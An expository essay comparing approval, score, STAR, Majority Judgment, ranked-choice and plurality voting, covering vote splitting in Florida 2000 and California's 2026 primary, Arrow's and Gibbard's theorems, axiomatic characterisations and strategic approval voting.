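# Approval Voting and Other Cardinal Voting Methods: The Case Against Plurality and the Record of Adoption

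## Vote splitting under plurality, and how rating ballots work

A voting method is a rule that turns marked ballots into a winner. Most American elections for a single office use plurality voting, or first-past-the-post, in which each voter marks one candidate and the candidate with the most marks wins. This works well enough with two candidates, since the winner has a majority. With three or more, the winner may have far less than a majority, and the outcome can depend on how many similar candidates are running.

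Reformers propose two kinds of replacement for plurality. Under ranked methods, voters put the candidates in order. Under cardinal methods, they grade each candidate separately, so giving one a high grade does not stop them from giving another a high grade too. In approval voting, the simplest cardinal method, voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Two American cities have adopted it, Fargo, North Dakota, in 2018 and St. Louis, Missouri, in 2020. Much of the evidence in the dispute comes from campaigners against plurality, chiefly the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, and FairVote, which promotes ranked-choice voting, a ranked method.

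### Florida in 2000 and California in 2026

Vote splitting occurs when similar candidates divide the same supporters, leaving each with fewer votes. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described it in 1770, with an example in which several like-minded candidates divide a majority's votes and a minority candidate comes first. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, cites the American presidential election of 1912, when Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft, a former and a sitting Republican president, split a majority of the popular vote and Woodrow Wilson won.

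The 2000 presidential election in Florida is the example of vote splitting most Americans know. George W. Bush won the state, and therefore the presidency, by 537 votes over Al Gore. Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, ran to Gore's left and received more than 97,000 votes there. Brams and Fishburn (2003), in *Going from Theory to Practice*, cite polls in which most Nader supporters named Gore as their second choice, and conclude that Gore would have won Florida if those voters could have voted for both candidates. Gore needed a net gain of only 538 votes, about half a percent of Nader's total. However, some Nader voters preferred Bush or would have stayed home without Nader, and supporters of minor candidates such as Pat Buchanan could also have voted for Bush. The conclusion is probably right given these numbers, but it relies on polls about second choices, which may not match how people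 would have voted.

California's primary for governor on June 2, 2026 had many more candidates to split the vote. The California Secretary of State (2026) listed 61, including 24 Democrats and 12 Republicans. In the state's top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot regardless of party, each voter marks one, and the two with the most votes go on to November. This is a version of the top-two runoff, in which the two leading candidates from the first round face each other in a second election.

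In March 2026, it looked as though California's top-two primary might leave Democrats without a candidate for governor on the November ballot, in a state where they outnumber registered Republicans by more than two to one. *Voters disengaged and largely unenthusiastic about California's upcoming gubernatorial primary election* (DiCamillo, 2026) reports a Berkeley IGS poll of 3,889 likely voters in which two Republicans led, Steve Hilton with 17 percent and Chad Bianco with 16. Eight Democrats shared 51 percent, and none had more than 13. The Republicans' lead was close to the poll's margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a Democratic lockout was only a possibility.

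| Candidate | Party | March poll (%) | June result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier Becerra | Democrat | 5 | 28.1 |
| Steve Hilton | Republican | 17 | 24.7 |
| Tom Steyer | Democrat | 10 | 22.9 |
| Chad Bianco | Republican | 16 | 10.2 |
| Katie Porter | Democrat | 13 | 4.4 |
| Matt Mahan | Democrat | 4 | 3.5 |
| Eric Swalwell | Democrat | 13 | withdrew in April |

The June column uses the certified counts in the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Election Results* (2026). The shares usually quoted for Becerra and Hilton, 28 and 24.6 percent, appear in California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), a release from a group sponsoring an initiative for approval voting in the state's primaries. The newspaper's shares are slightly higher, probably because its total leaves out write-in votes. By either count, about 47 percent of voters marked a candidate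 who did not advance.

Because the ballot did not prevent vote splitting, politicians and voters tried to limit it themselves between March and June. According to Abridged's *Five takeaways from California's election, from Congress to the governor's race*, the Democratic chair, Rusty Hicks, commissioned a poll to push some of the weakest candidates out. Swalwell quit, President Trump endorsed Hilton, and scattered Democrats moved to Becerra and Steyer. The Daily Signal's *California's GOP on Cusp of a Nominee* recounts that Hilton then urged Bianco to drop out, warning that a Republican split could put two Democrats on the November ballot. Bianco stayed in and took about 941,000 votes. Hilton finished only 166,000 ahead of Steyer, so a modest further shift from Hilton to Bianco would have left the Republicans without a November candidate, despite winning roughly 35 percent of the vote.

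Neither lockout happened, and there is little evidence that the primary produced the wrong governor. Becerra led with 29 percent in the California Elections and Policy Poll (2026), a university survey of 735 likely voters in late May. In head-to-head questions, he led Steyer by 37 to 26 and Hilton by 58 to 35. He won in November with about 66 percent of the vote, as Trageser (2026) reported in *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*. The primary does show how much guesswork the rule demanded. Voters had to vote strategically, which means choosing a ballot for its likely effect on the result, given what others are expected to do. Nobody can tell from the ballots whether voters deserted the candidates they liked least or merely the ones with poor polls in April, because even the cast vote record, the anonymous electronic record of how each ballot was marked,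 holds only one mark per voter for this race.

### One electorate, seven methods

An invented electorate of 100 voters makes it easier to see what each method does with the same opinions. Candidates A and B come from one broad camp and C from the other. The voters fall into three groups, each with a ranking and with scores from 0 to 5:

| Voters | Ranking | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
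|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | A > B > C | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 26 | B > A > C | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | C > B > A | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Under plurality voting, C wins with 40 votes to A's 34 and B's 26, although 60 of the 100 voters put C last. This is an example of vote splitting, because those 60 voters divided their votes between A and B.

A useful standard for comparison is the Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a one-to-one contest. In this example, that candidate is B. B would beat A by 66 to 34, with support from the 26 voters who like B best and the 40 who support C. B would beat C by 60 to 40, with support from both groups in the larger camp. Some electorates have no Condorcet winner because, for example, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A.

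A top-two runoff sends C and A to a second round, where A wins 60 to 40 if the same people turn out with the same opinions. Ranked-choice voting reaches the same result with one ballot. Voters rank the candidates, and officials eliminate the last-placed candidate, transfer those ballots to the next choice on each, and repeat until somebody has a majority. B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, all 26 of B's ballots go to A, and A beats C 60 to 40. Both methods prevent vote splitting from electing C, but neither elects B, whom 66 voters prefer to A. Brams and Fishburn object that ranked-choice voting in general can eliminate a centrist early and elect somebody less acceptable to a majority.

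The cardinal methods use the scores. In score voting (range voting is another name for it) voters give each candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the highest total or average wins. The totals are:

- A: 34 × 5 + 26 × 3 + 40 × 0 = 248
- B: 34 × 4 + 26 × 5 + 40 × 1 = 306
- C: 34 × 0 + 26 × 0 + 40 × 5 = 200

B wins with an average of 3.06. C, the plurality winner, comes last.

STAR voting, short for "score then automatic runoff", adds a runoff between the two highest scorers, here B and A. Each ballot counts as one vote for whichever of the two the voter scored higher, and B wins 66 to 34. The 40 supporters of C each give B a full vote, even though they scored B only 1 and A 0, because the runoff ignores the size of the gap.

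Majority Judgment replaces numbers with verbal grades, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when a candidate's 100 grades are ordered from worst to best. If 5 stands for "excellent", 4 for "very good", 3 for "good" and 0 for "reject", then B's median is "very good", A's is "good" and C's is "reject", so B wins again. Because the method uses the median, extreme grades have little effect on the result. If the 26 voters who gave B a 5 had given a 4, B's median would not have changed.

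Approval totals can't be worked out from rankings alone, because a ranking doesn't show where a voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose that everyone in the first two groups approves both A and B, and that ten of C's supporters approve B as well as C. Then A has 60 approvals, B has 70 and C has 40. The other 30 supporters of C are bullet voting, which means marking only one candidate when more are allowed, whatever the reason. A candidate's approval rate is the share of ballots on which that candidate is approved, so B's is 70 percent. Dividing by the 170 marks on the 100 ballots would instead give 41 percent, making a broadly acceptable winner look weak.

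| Method | Final count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | C 40, A 34, B 26 | C |
| Top-two runoff | A 60, C 40 | A |
| Ranked-choice voting | A 60, C 40 | A |
| Score voting | B 306, A 248, C 200 | B |
| STAR voting | B 66, A 34 | B |
| Majority Judgment | medians B 4, A 3, C 0 | B |
| Approval voting | B 70, A 60, C 40 | B |

The example is constructed to favour B, and changing one group's ratings can change the winner. If A's 34 supporters give B a 2 instead of a 4 and all other ratings stay the same, B's total falls to 238, below A's 248, and score voting elects A. Majority Judgment also elects A, since B's median is now 2. STAR voting still elects B, because the same two candidates reach the runoff and the same 66 voters prefer B. The cardinal methods can therefore elect different candidates from the same ballots. Score voting and Majority Judgment respond to how strongly voters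 feel, while STAR voting uses strength of feeling to choose the finalists and then elects the one more voters prefer.

The approval result is also fragile. Without the ten crossover approvals from C's supporters, A and B would tie at 60, and A's supporters could elect A by not approving B. Only empirical evidence can show how often real electorates resemble this one and how often real voters withhold approvals.

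### How the modern proposal arose

Approval voting has precedents, including elections in medieval Venice, but several people independently came up with the modern proposal in the 1970s. One was Weber, a graduate student at Cornell who had backed losing candidates in two split elections. In New York's 1970 U.S. Senate race, the Democratic and Liberal-Republican nominees divided the liberal vote and the Conservative won with 39 percent. In Ithaca's mayoral election the next year, the Democratic nominee won with 29.1 percent to the Republican nominee's 28.9, while two independent Republicans had 31.8 percent between them and an independent Democrat had 10.2. Weber says these two results prompted the idea, and Brams and Fishburn believe he was the first to use the name "approval voting".

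Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, came to approval voting separately. In 1976 Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, gave him a short essay about "negative voting", in which a voter may cast one vote either for or against a candidate. Brams and Weber met at a Cornell workshop that summer and saw that the two methods are equivalent with three candidates, because a vote against C changes the margins between candidates in the same way as approving A and B.

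With four or more candidates, approval voting gives voters more ways to affect the margins than negative voting does. An approval ballot with *k* candidates can be filled in 2^*k* ways, but marking everybody or nobody leaves the margins unchanged, so 2^*k* − 2 ballots have an effect. Negative voting allows 2*k* ballots, *k* for a candidate and *k* against one, and plurality allows only *k*. With three candidates, approval and negative voting each allow 6 effective ballots. With four, approval voting allows 14 and negative voting allows 8, and the six extra approval ballots are those that support two of the four candidates.

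Brams met the mathematician Peter Fishburn at a conference in 1977, and they began a long collaboration. Their first joint article, in 1978, set out the formal properties of approval voting and applied it to the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a third candidate against Richard Nixon and Hubert Humphrey. The article drew on research by Brams's former student Roderick Kiewiet, who found that approval voting would have enlarged Nixon's victory, unlike the usual example of a spoiler making the leading candidate lose. A book followed in 1983. In 1979 Brams had also begun a campaign to bring approval voting to New Hampshire's 1980 presidential primaries. It received national press coverage and a hearing before both legislative chambers, but the bill never left committee.

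### Six predictions

Brams and Fishburn made their case for approval voting to legislators and later to professional societies. It rests on six claims that, by their own account, barely changed over the years, and each can be read as a prediction. They wrote as advocates, and in 2003 they had ballots from scientific societies but no current public election to draw on.

1. Voters get more flexible options. They can mark a single favourite as before, mark everyone they find acceptable, or add a viable candidate to a long shot. That much is true by definition, since every valid plurality ballot is also a valid approval ballot. The open question is whether voters use the extra marks. If nearly all of them bullet vote, the new method will behave like the old one.

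2. The strongest candidate wins. Brams and Fishburn put this sharply: Condorcet winners almost always win under approval voting, while under plurality they often lose. Checking it takes more than approval ballots, because approvals alone do not reveal whom a voter prefers among the approved. Researchers need rankings or scores from the same voters.

3. Campaigns become less negative. A candidate who wants approvals from a rival's supporters has reason not to insult the rival. There is an obvious reply, which is that every approval the rival collects still counts against the candidate, so attacks keep some of their use. Which incentive wins out is an empirical matter.

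4. Turnout rises, because people who fear wasting a vote, or cannot choose between two candidates, have less reason to stay at home. This will be hard to isolate. Turnout in California's primaries for governor rose from 33.2 percent of registered voters in 2022 to 40.8 percent in 2026, in figures from the California Secretary of State (2026), with no change of voting method at all. Any effect of approval voting has to stand out against swings of that size.

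5. Minority candidates, meaning those with small followings, get their proper due. Their supporters need not desert them for a stronger contender, so the returns should record their real level of support even when they lose. If so, long shots should do markedly better in approval rate than in plurality share, and better by a wider margin than the front-runners.

6. Adoption is easy. Voters understand the method, existing machines can count it, and an ordinary statute is enough, since in Brams and Fishburn's reading no state constitution forbids it. The point about machines has a simple basis, which Weber explains: most of them already handle races for several seats, where voters may mark, say, up to three names, and officials need only raise that limit to the number of candidates. Political ease is another matter. In 2003 Brams and Fishburn themselves called the method's success mixed, and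 put its absence from public elections down mainly to a lack of support from insiders.

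## What the theorems say for and against rating ballots

Brams and Fishburn's claim that approval voting elects the strongest candidate rests on a theorem from the 1970s, and advocates of score voting and Majority Judgment have their own theorems. The context for all of these is Kenneth Arrow's older and more famous impossibility theorem, which many people take to mean that no voting method can be satisfactory.

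### Arrow's theorem and the ballots it covers

Arrow, an economist, was still a graduate student when he proved the theorem. He asked which procedures can turn the voters' individual rankings of the candidates into one ranking for the whole group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, and each sounds modest:

1. The procedure works whatever rankings the voters happen to hold.
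2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle with A above B, B above C and C above A.
3. If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
4. No single voter's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how the voters rank those two against each other. Theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two candidates. Majority votes between each pair of candidates violate the second. If one voter ranks the candidates ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

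Plurality breaks the fifth condition. In the 100-voter example, C finished ahead of A by 40 votes to 34. If the 26 voters who ranked B first had put A first instead, A would have finished ahead of C by 60 to 40, though no voter would have changed the order in which they ranked A and C. Borda's method, which awards points by position in each ranking, also breaks the condition. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD, with four points for first place and one for last. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although all three voters still rank A and B in the same order as before.

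The theorem covers only procedures that start from rankings, though some political theorists, following William Riker, concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an illusion. A voter who thinks A good and B acceptable submits the same ranking as one who thinks A good and B terrible, but their graded ballots differ. With graded ballots, the fifth condition requires the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on the grades voters give those two. Score voting meets this condition because each candidate's total depends only on that candidate's scores, and it meets the other four as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking candidates by their median grade also meets all five when the number of voters is odd. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that letting voters sort candidates into classes such as "good" and "bad" "changes the nature of voting".

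Cardinal ballots escape Arrow's theorem because the fifth condition, when applied to them, concerns the marks on the ballot rather than the preferences behind them. The value of that escape therefore depends on how meaningful the marks are. Extra information can't be the general explanation, because although a ballot with a long rating scale holds more information than a ranking, an approval ballot tells officials less than a full ranking does about a voter who ranks three candidates without ties. The escape also gives no protection against tactical voting, since a separate theorem of Allan Gibbard's on strategic voting covers rating ballots too.

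### Whether scores share a unit

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", where utility is the economist's word for how good an outcome is for a person. If one voter's 4 and another voter's 4 stand for different amounts of utility, their sum has no clear meaning. Lionel Robbins had made a related argument in 1932, that no science can establish that one person's gain outweighs another's loss, so economists who recommend policies with winners and losers are making value judgments. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring strength of preference is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result, because the measurements must also be comparable between people.

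The 100-voter example has this problem. B won under score voting when A's supporters gave B a 4, and lost when they gave B a 2. A ballot doesn't show whether a 2 comes from a voter who dislikes B or one who grades strictly.

Hillinger (2005) replies in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* that Robbins was writing about economists' advice, whereas in an election the voters do the judging. He adds that every decision short of unanimity helps some people and hurts others, so a society that refuses to compare gains and losses openly still does so implicitly. He also argues that people routinely rate students, products and politicians on a fixed scale and average the results, and that only political elections forbid it.

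In Hillinger's positive argument, delegates choose a voting rule before they know what they will want in future elections. Each delegate assumes an equal chance of ending up with any voter's preferences, so the expected value of electing a candidate is the average of that candidate's scores. A delegate who wants the highest expected value will therefore choose the rule that elects the candidate with the highest average. The argument assumes that scores measure utility on a scale all voters share, which Arrow denied. Sen's case for richer information also may not fully carry over to elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that Sen was arguing about planners who rank social conditions, and that relying on rankings alone may be easier to justify for a voting method.

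Another approach makes the scores comparable by force. Under relative utilitarianism, which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed in 1999, every voter's favourite counts as 1, every voter's least favourite counts as 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion. Each voter then has the same range. The cost is the independence condition, and Arrow had already given an example that shows why:

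| Voters | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two voters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One voter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The totals are 2.5 for x and 2.8 for y, so y wins. Everyone ranks z last. If z withdraws and each voter's values are rescaled again to run from 0 to 1, the first two voters give 1 to x and 0 to y, the third does the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1.

Hillinger answers that the stretching is the mistake. On a fixed scale, y is worth 0.9 to the first two voters whether or not z is running. Macé (2015) similarly argues in *Voting with Evaluations* that rescaling makes sense when people have no common scale, but not necessarily when the ballot supplies one. Defenders of score voting must therefore choose between a fixed scale, which preserves independence but relies on voters to use it alike, and rescaling, which gives voters equal ranges but lets a hopeless candidate change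 the result. The preprint *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026) equalises all voters' inputs and proves that the resulting system meets Arrow's conditions. If the equalising depends on who is running, Arrow's example applies to it as well.

Perhaps the best defence of score voting rests on equal influence rather than on measuring satisfaction. If voters could write any number, one of them could decide the election by writing an enormous one. Pivato (2014), in *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, includes the absence of such "minority overrides" among the conditions that lead to score voting, where every score lies between fixed limits. On this reading, the unit common to all voters' scores is a share of political power, which the rules can distribute equally, so nobody has to claim that two voters who give a 4 are equally satisfied.

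Majority Judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised, compares candidates by their median grade instead of adding scores. The verbal grades need only have an order, so the step from "poor" to "good" need not equal the step from "good" to "excellent". Voters do need to mean roughly the same thing by each word. Balinski and Laraki say voters must share a "common language" of grades, but don't define it precisely. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters' thresholds for awarding the grades may differ widely, the grades hold no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies. Whether real voters share such a language is an empirical question.

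### Voters who see only good and bad candidates

Brams and Fishburn's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that each voter sorts the candidates into good and bad, and is indifferent among the good ones and among the bad ones. Theorists call these preferences dichotomous. The theorem has two halves, both with short proofs.

The first half is that the voter's best ballot, however others vote, marks all the good candidates and none of the bad ones. To see why, we can hold everyone else's ballots fixed, assume that officials break ties by lot, and correct any other ballot one mark at a time.

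- Add a missing mark for a good candidate. Only that candidate's total changes. The winners stay the same, or the good candidate joins a tie for first place, or the good candidate goes from a tie to an outright win.
- Remove a mark from a bad candidate. Again only one total changes. The winners stay the same, or the bad candidate drops out of a tie, or the bad candidate falls from an outright win into a tie.

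No correction can lower the chance that a good candidate wins, and making enough corrections turns any ballot into one that marks all the good candidates and no others.

The second half is that approval voting elects the Condorcet winner, if there is one, when all voters are of this kind and vote this way. For any two candidates X and Y, voters who think both good mark both, and voters who think both bad mark neither, so these voters don't affect the gap between the totals. Voters who prefer X mark X and not Y, and voters who prefer Y do the opposite. X's lead in approvals therefore equals X's lead in a one-to-one contest, so a candidate who beats every rival one to one must have the most approvals. Majority preferences cannot form a cycle either, because they follow the order of the approval totals. Dominik Peters's 2021 Harvard lecture, also called *Approval Voting*, proves slightly different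 versions of both halves.

Few voters are likely to fit the assumption in a crowded race. With three candidates there are 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed, and six of them have exactly two levels. With four candidates, 14 of 75 do, and with five, 30 of 541. These counts don't show how many people hold each ranking, but the second half of the theorem assumes that every voter fits. The Florida voters who preferred Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush did not fit. For such a voter, marking Gore as well as Nader helps if Bush is the threat and hurts if the contest is between Nader and Gore, so no ballot is best in every case. Hillinger, who favours cardinal methods in general, also doubts the assumption, because people often feel neutral about a candidate and most rating scales have five or six values.

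Without it, Peters's lecture concedes, approval voting comes with few guarantees. The same rankings can produce different winners depending on where voters draw the line, which is the core of the mathematician Donald Saari's case against the method. A reviewer of *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022) gives an example based on a point of Balinski and Laraki's, with five voters and two candidates:

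| Voter | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | acceptable | poor |
| 2 | acceptable | acceptable |
| 3 | acceptable | good |
| 4 | good | good |
| 5 | good | very good |

If "approve" means at least acceptable, A wins by 5 to 4. If it means at least good, B wins by 3 to 2. The reviewer calls such outcomes arbitrary, which is a little strong. With only two candidates, a voter who prefers one has good reason to mark only that one, and then B wins by 2 to 1. The example is a stronger objection to approval voting when voters take "approve" literally.

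### Axioms that single out each method

A different line of theory starts from a list of conditions, or axioms, and proves that only one method meets them all. Fishburn published a direct proof of this kind for approval voting in 1978. In the version Peters teaches, approval voting is the only way of counting approval ballots that meets three axioms:

- Reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, the groups together elect exactly those common winners.
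- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the winners are the candidates that voter approves.
- Disjoint equality: if there are two voters and they approve no candidate in common, every candidate that either of them approves ties for first place.

The proof works by adding imaginary voters. Suppose a rule meets the three axioms but elects C in an election where B has more approvals. The proof pairs each voter who approves B but not C with a new voter who approves only C, each who approves C but not B with one who approves only B, and each who approves neither with one who approves both. Voters who already approve both need no partner. The two voters in each pair share no approved candidate, and between them they approve both B and C, so disjoint equality makes B and C joint winners within the pair. By reinforcement, B and C are both among the winners of the enlarged election.

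B had more approvals than C, so the added voters include more for C alone than for B alone. By the axioms, C is the only winner when these voters are counted separately. C also won among the original voters, so by reinforcement C is the only winner of the enlarged election, which contradicts the previous result. By a similar argument, every candidate with the most approvals must be among the winners.

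Brandl and Peters (2022), in *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences*, give eight such characterisations, all using reinforcement, which the paper calls consistency. Disjoint equality can be replaced, for example, by the requirement that voters with two-level preferences never gain by misreporting them. Vorsatz, in *Approval Voting on Dichotomous Preferences*, characterises approval voting without reinforcement, using equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of candidates, strict responsiveness to added support and immunity to strategic voting. Vorsatz presents the result as an extension of Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which characterised majority rule between two candidates.

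These results are good reasons for counting approval ballots in the ordinary way, though even that conclusion can depend heavily on one axiom. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) shows that weakening a single condition lets in a family of rules under which a mark counts for less on a ballot with more marks. The theorems are weaker reasons for using approval ballots at all, since most of them take those ballots as given. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* drops that assumption, and its three general axioms lead to a family of rules that includes both approval voting and plurality, so choosing between the two requires something beyond those axioms.

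Macé shows that six axioms together lead to score voting when grades run from 0 to 1 and there are at least three voters. The first two require that voters be treated equally and that candidate A rank above candidate B if some voters grade A higher than B and none grade A lower. The next two are continuity, which requires that small changes in grades never cause jumps in the ranking, and separability, which requires that a voter who gives two candidates the same grade have no effect on which of them finishes higher. Any rule that meets these four must convert each grade to a value and rank candidates by the sum of their values. The last two axioms make each value equal the grade itself. They require tied candidates to stay tied if everyone's grades for them shrink by the same factor, and also if every grade is subtracted from 1.

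On a scale with a limited number of steps, two axioms are enough to characterize score voting. One is the requirement about higher grades, and the other is compensation, which says that a candidate's standing does not change when one voter raises the candidate's grade by one step and another lowers it by one step. Compensation amounts to assuming that voters' grades share a common unit. Anyone who shares Arrow's doubts about such a unit will reject it, so the theorem shows what defenders of score voting are committed to but gives a sceptic no new reason to agree.

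Pivato adds an argument from expressiveness. *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, an advocates' page, explains that one method is at least as expressive as another if it allows all the same ballots and more, and gives the same results whenever voters use only the shared ballots. Score voting is at least as expressive as approval voting because voters can always use only the top and bottom scores.

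### What happens when a losing candidate drops out

Under approval voting, score voting and Majority Judgment, giving a candidate a higher grade or adding an approval never hurts that candidate. Approval and score voting also reward turning out, because an extra ballot that rates X above Y always improves X's position against Y.

The most advertised property of rating methods is that removing a losing candidate does not change the winner. If voters' other marks stay the same, so do the remaining candidates' totals and medians. Under approval voting, winners also still win and losers still lose when a new candidate enters whom exactly the same voters approve as an existing one. A method with both properties should not suffer from vote splitting. STAR voting lacks the first, because removing the losing finalist lets a third candidate into the runoff, who may beat the former winner.

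The property depends mostly on the condition about the remaining marks. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) illustrates the property with an election in which each voter supports only a favourite. When one candidate leaves, that candidate's supporters support nobody. The paper defends this as legal, and as rational for voters who see no difference between the other candidates, but many voters would see a difference and mark at least one of them.

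Suppose the first two of Arrow's three voters approve x and y, to keep z out, and the third approves only y. Then y wins by 3 to 2. If z withdraws before the election, the first two voters no longer have any reason to approve y, so they approve only x, and x wins by 2 to 1. The withdrawal of a candidate whom everyone ranked last changes the winner, even though everyone's opinions of x and y stayed the same. Hillinger accepts the underlying point, noting that voters have a strong incentive to use the whole scale when only two candidates remain.

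Cardinal methods fully satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives only after people have voted. In Arrow's own example, a candidate dies after the polls close, and officials can ignore that candidate's marks and leave the rest alone. When a candidate enters or withdraws before the election, the result depends on how voters adjust, though supporters of a newcomer can keep their other marks. Scholars dispute how much strict independence matters. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argued that voters' opinions of Nader were relevant to the choice between Gore and Bush in 2000, given that Nader was on the ballot.

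### When a majority's favourite loses

The main objection to approval and score voting is that a candidate can be the first choice of most voters and still lose. Take 100 voters and two candidates. The 55 who prefer A give A a 5 and B a 4, and the other 45 give A a 0 and B a 5. If voters approve everyone they score 4 or 5, the methods divide as follows:

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
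| Plurality voting | 55 | 45 | A |
| Approval voting | 55 | 100 | B |
| Score voting | 275 | 445 | B |
| STAR voting (runoff) | 55 | 45 | A |
| Majority Judgment (median) | 5 | 4 | A |

A majority's favourite candidate wins under STAR voting if the candidate reaches the runoff, and under Majority Judgment if that majority gives the candidate the top grade. With more than two candidates, the favourite may miss the STAR runoff. The favourite can also lose under Majority Judgment if members of the majority give the candidate different grades.

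Defenders of approval and score voting reply that B is the better choice because almost everybody is content with B, whereas 45 voters can't stand A. In his article *Approval Voting*, Weber describes a similar case, in which just over half the voters slightly prefer one candidate and the rest strongly prefer the other. People who did not yet know which group they would belong to would want the second candidate to win. But Weber adds that no voting system for a single election can produce this result when voters act in their own interest. A's 55 supporters can leave B unmarked, and then A wins.

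That weakens both the objection and the defence. With two candidates, a majority can elect its favourite if it wants to, and the broadly acceptable B wins only if A's supporters are generous or careless. With three or more, the objection regains some force, because A's supporters may mark B as insurance against C without knowing that they are a majority and don't need it. Another paper by Pivato (2014) gives conditions under which the conflict disappears, because in a large population any method that always elects Condorcet winners also elects the candidate with the highest total utility. Simulations and experiments can test how often real electorates meet such conditions.

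Majority Judgment has a different weakness, which is that voters can hurt their favourite by turning out. Macé gives an example with three voters in which the third grades two candidates equally, and yet the level of that equal grade decides which of them wins. A small change to the third voter's grades produces the turnout problem:

| Voter | Grade for U | Grade for V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Very Good |
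| 2 | Poor | Very Poor |
| 3 | Excellent | Very Good |

When the number of grades is even, the method uses the lower of the two middle grades. If the third voter stays home, U's median is Poor and V's is Very Poor, so U wins. If the third voter votes and grades U above V, U's median rises to Good but V's rises to Very Good, so V wins and the third voter would have done better not to vote.

Defenders of Majority Judgment can answer that medians limit what a voter gains by exaggerating and need no common unit. But Macé shows that, on a continuous scale, any rule that treats voters equally, respects higher grades, avoids sudden jumps and ignores voters who are indifferent between two candidates has to add up values. Supporters of the median therefore have to accept that indifferent voters can sometimes swing a result. Score voting avoids this problem, but its supporters have to defend the common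 unit.

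## Strategic voting with rating ballots

The theorems about independence and vote splitting take the marks on the ballot as given. But voters choose those marks, often with polls in mind, and some can get a result they prefer by marking a ballot that doesn't simply report their opinions.

### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no voting method can free every voter from strategic calculation if it leaves nothing to chance, allows at least three candidates to win and gives no single voter control of the result. Under any such method, some voter with some set of preferences has no ballot that is best whatever the other voters do. The theorem covers approval and score ballots as well as rankings. Methods can still differ in how much a strategic voter needs to know, and in who wins when many voters are strategic.

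Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters may hold any preferences, so it doesn't apply to Brams and Fishburn's voters, who divide candidates only into good and bad. It also doesn't apply if the electorate is certain to have a Condorcet winner and the rule is to elect that candidate. If X is the Condorcet winner and a voter prefers Y, the voter's ballot already counts for Y against X, so changing it can't help Y beat X. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) shows that, with an odd number of voters, the only other strategy-free methods under which any candidate can win are dictatorships and lotteries involving them. In real elections, though, voters can create a cycle by ranking candidates falsely. Officials then need another rule to pick a winner, which makes strategic voting possible again.

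### Where to draw the line

Under approval voting, a strategic voter mostly has to decide how far down their ranking to approve candidates. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, calls a ballot sincere if a voter who approves one candidate also approves everyone they like better. Somebody who ranks three candidates ABC has two useful sincere ballots, A alone and A with B. With ten candidates there are nine. Brams and Fishburn showed that voters should always approve their favourite and never their least-liked candidate, so with three candidates every sensible ballot is sincere. Voters never have to misstate their order of preference, but that order doesn't determine which sincere ballot to cast.

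Approval voting gives voters several honest ballots to choose from, which the political scientist Richard Niemi saw as a defect. He wrote in 1984 that the method therefore "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically", and he gave examples in which no ballot is best in all circumstances. Brams and Fishburn replied the next year, but Laslier notes that theorists then knew very little about how strategic approval voters would respond to one another. Niemi was right that voters face a decision the ballot paper doesn't explain, though that decision turns out to have a fairly simple form.

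A single vote matters only when it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 7 and C at 0, and has already marked A. Marking B as well can change the result in two situations:

- If B and C are about to tie, the mark can elect B instead of C, a gain of 7.
- If A and B are about to tie, the mark can elect B instead of A, a loss of 3.

If *p*(BC) and *p*(AB) are the chances of these two ties, the extra mark is worth making when 7 × *p*(BC) is greater than 3 × *p*(AB), so a B–C tie must be more than 3/7 as likely as an A–B tie. The chance of an A–C tie is irrelevant to the mark for B. If the voter valued B at only 2, the B–C tie would have to be more than four times as likely as the A–B tie. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2019) adds a term for three-way ties, which favours the extra mark when the voter values B above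 the midpoint between C and A.

Weber gives the general version in *Approval Voting*. For each candidate, the voter multiplies the chance of a tie with each rival by the candidate's value minus the rival's, then adds up the results. The voter approves every candidate whose sum is positive, which always includes the favourite and never the least-liked candidate. A voter with no idea who is in contention treats all ties as equally likely and so approves everyone better than the average candidate. The average here is 17/3, or about 5.7, so the voter approves B. With polls, the voter uses a weighted average in which strong contenders count for more.

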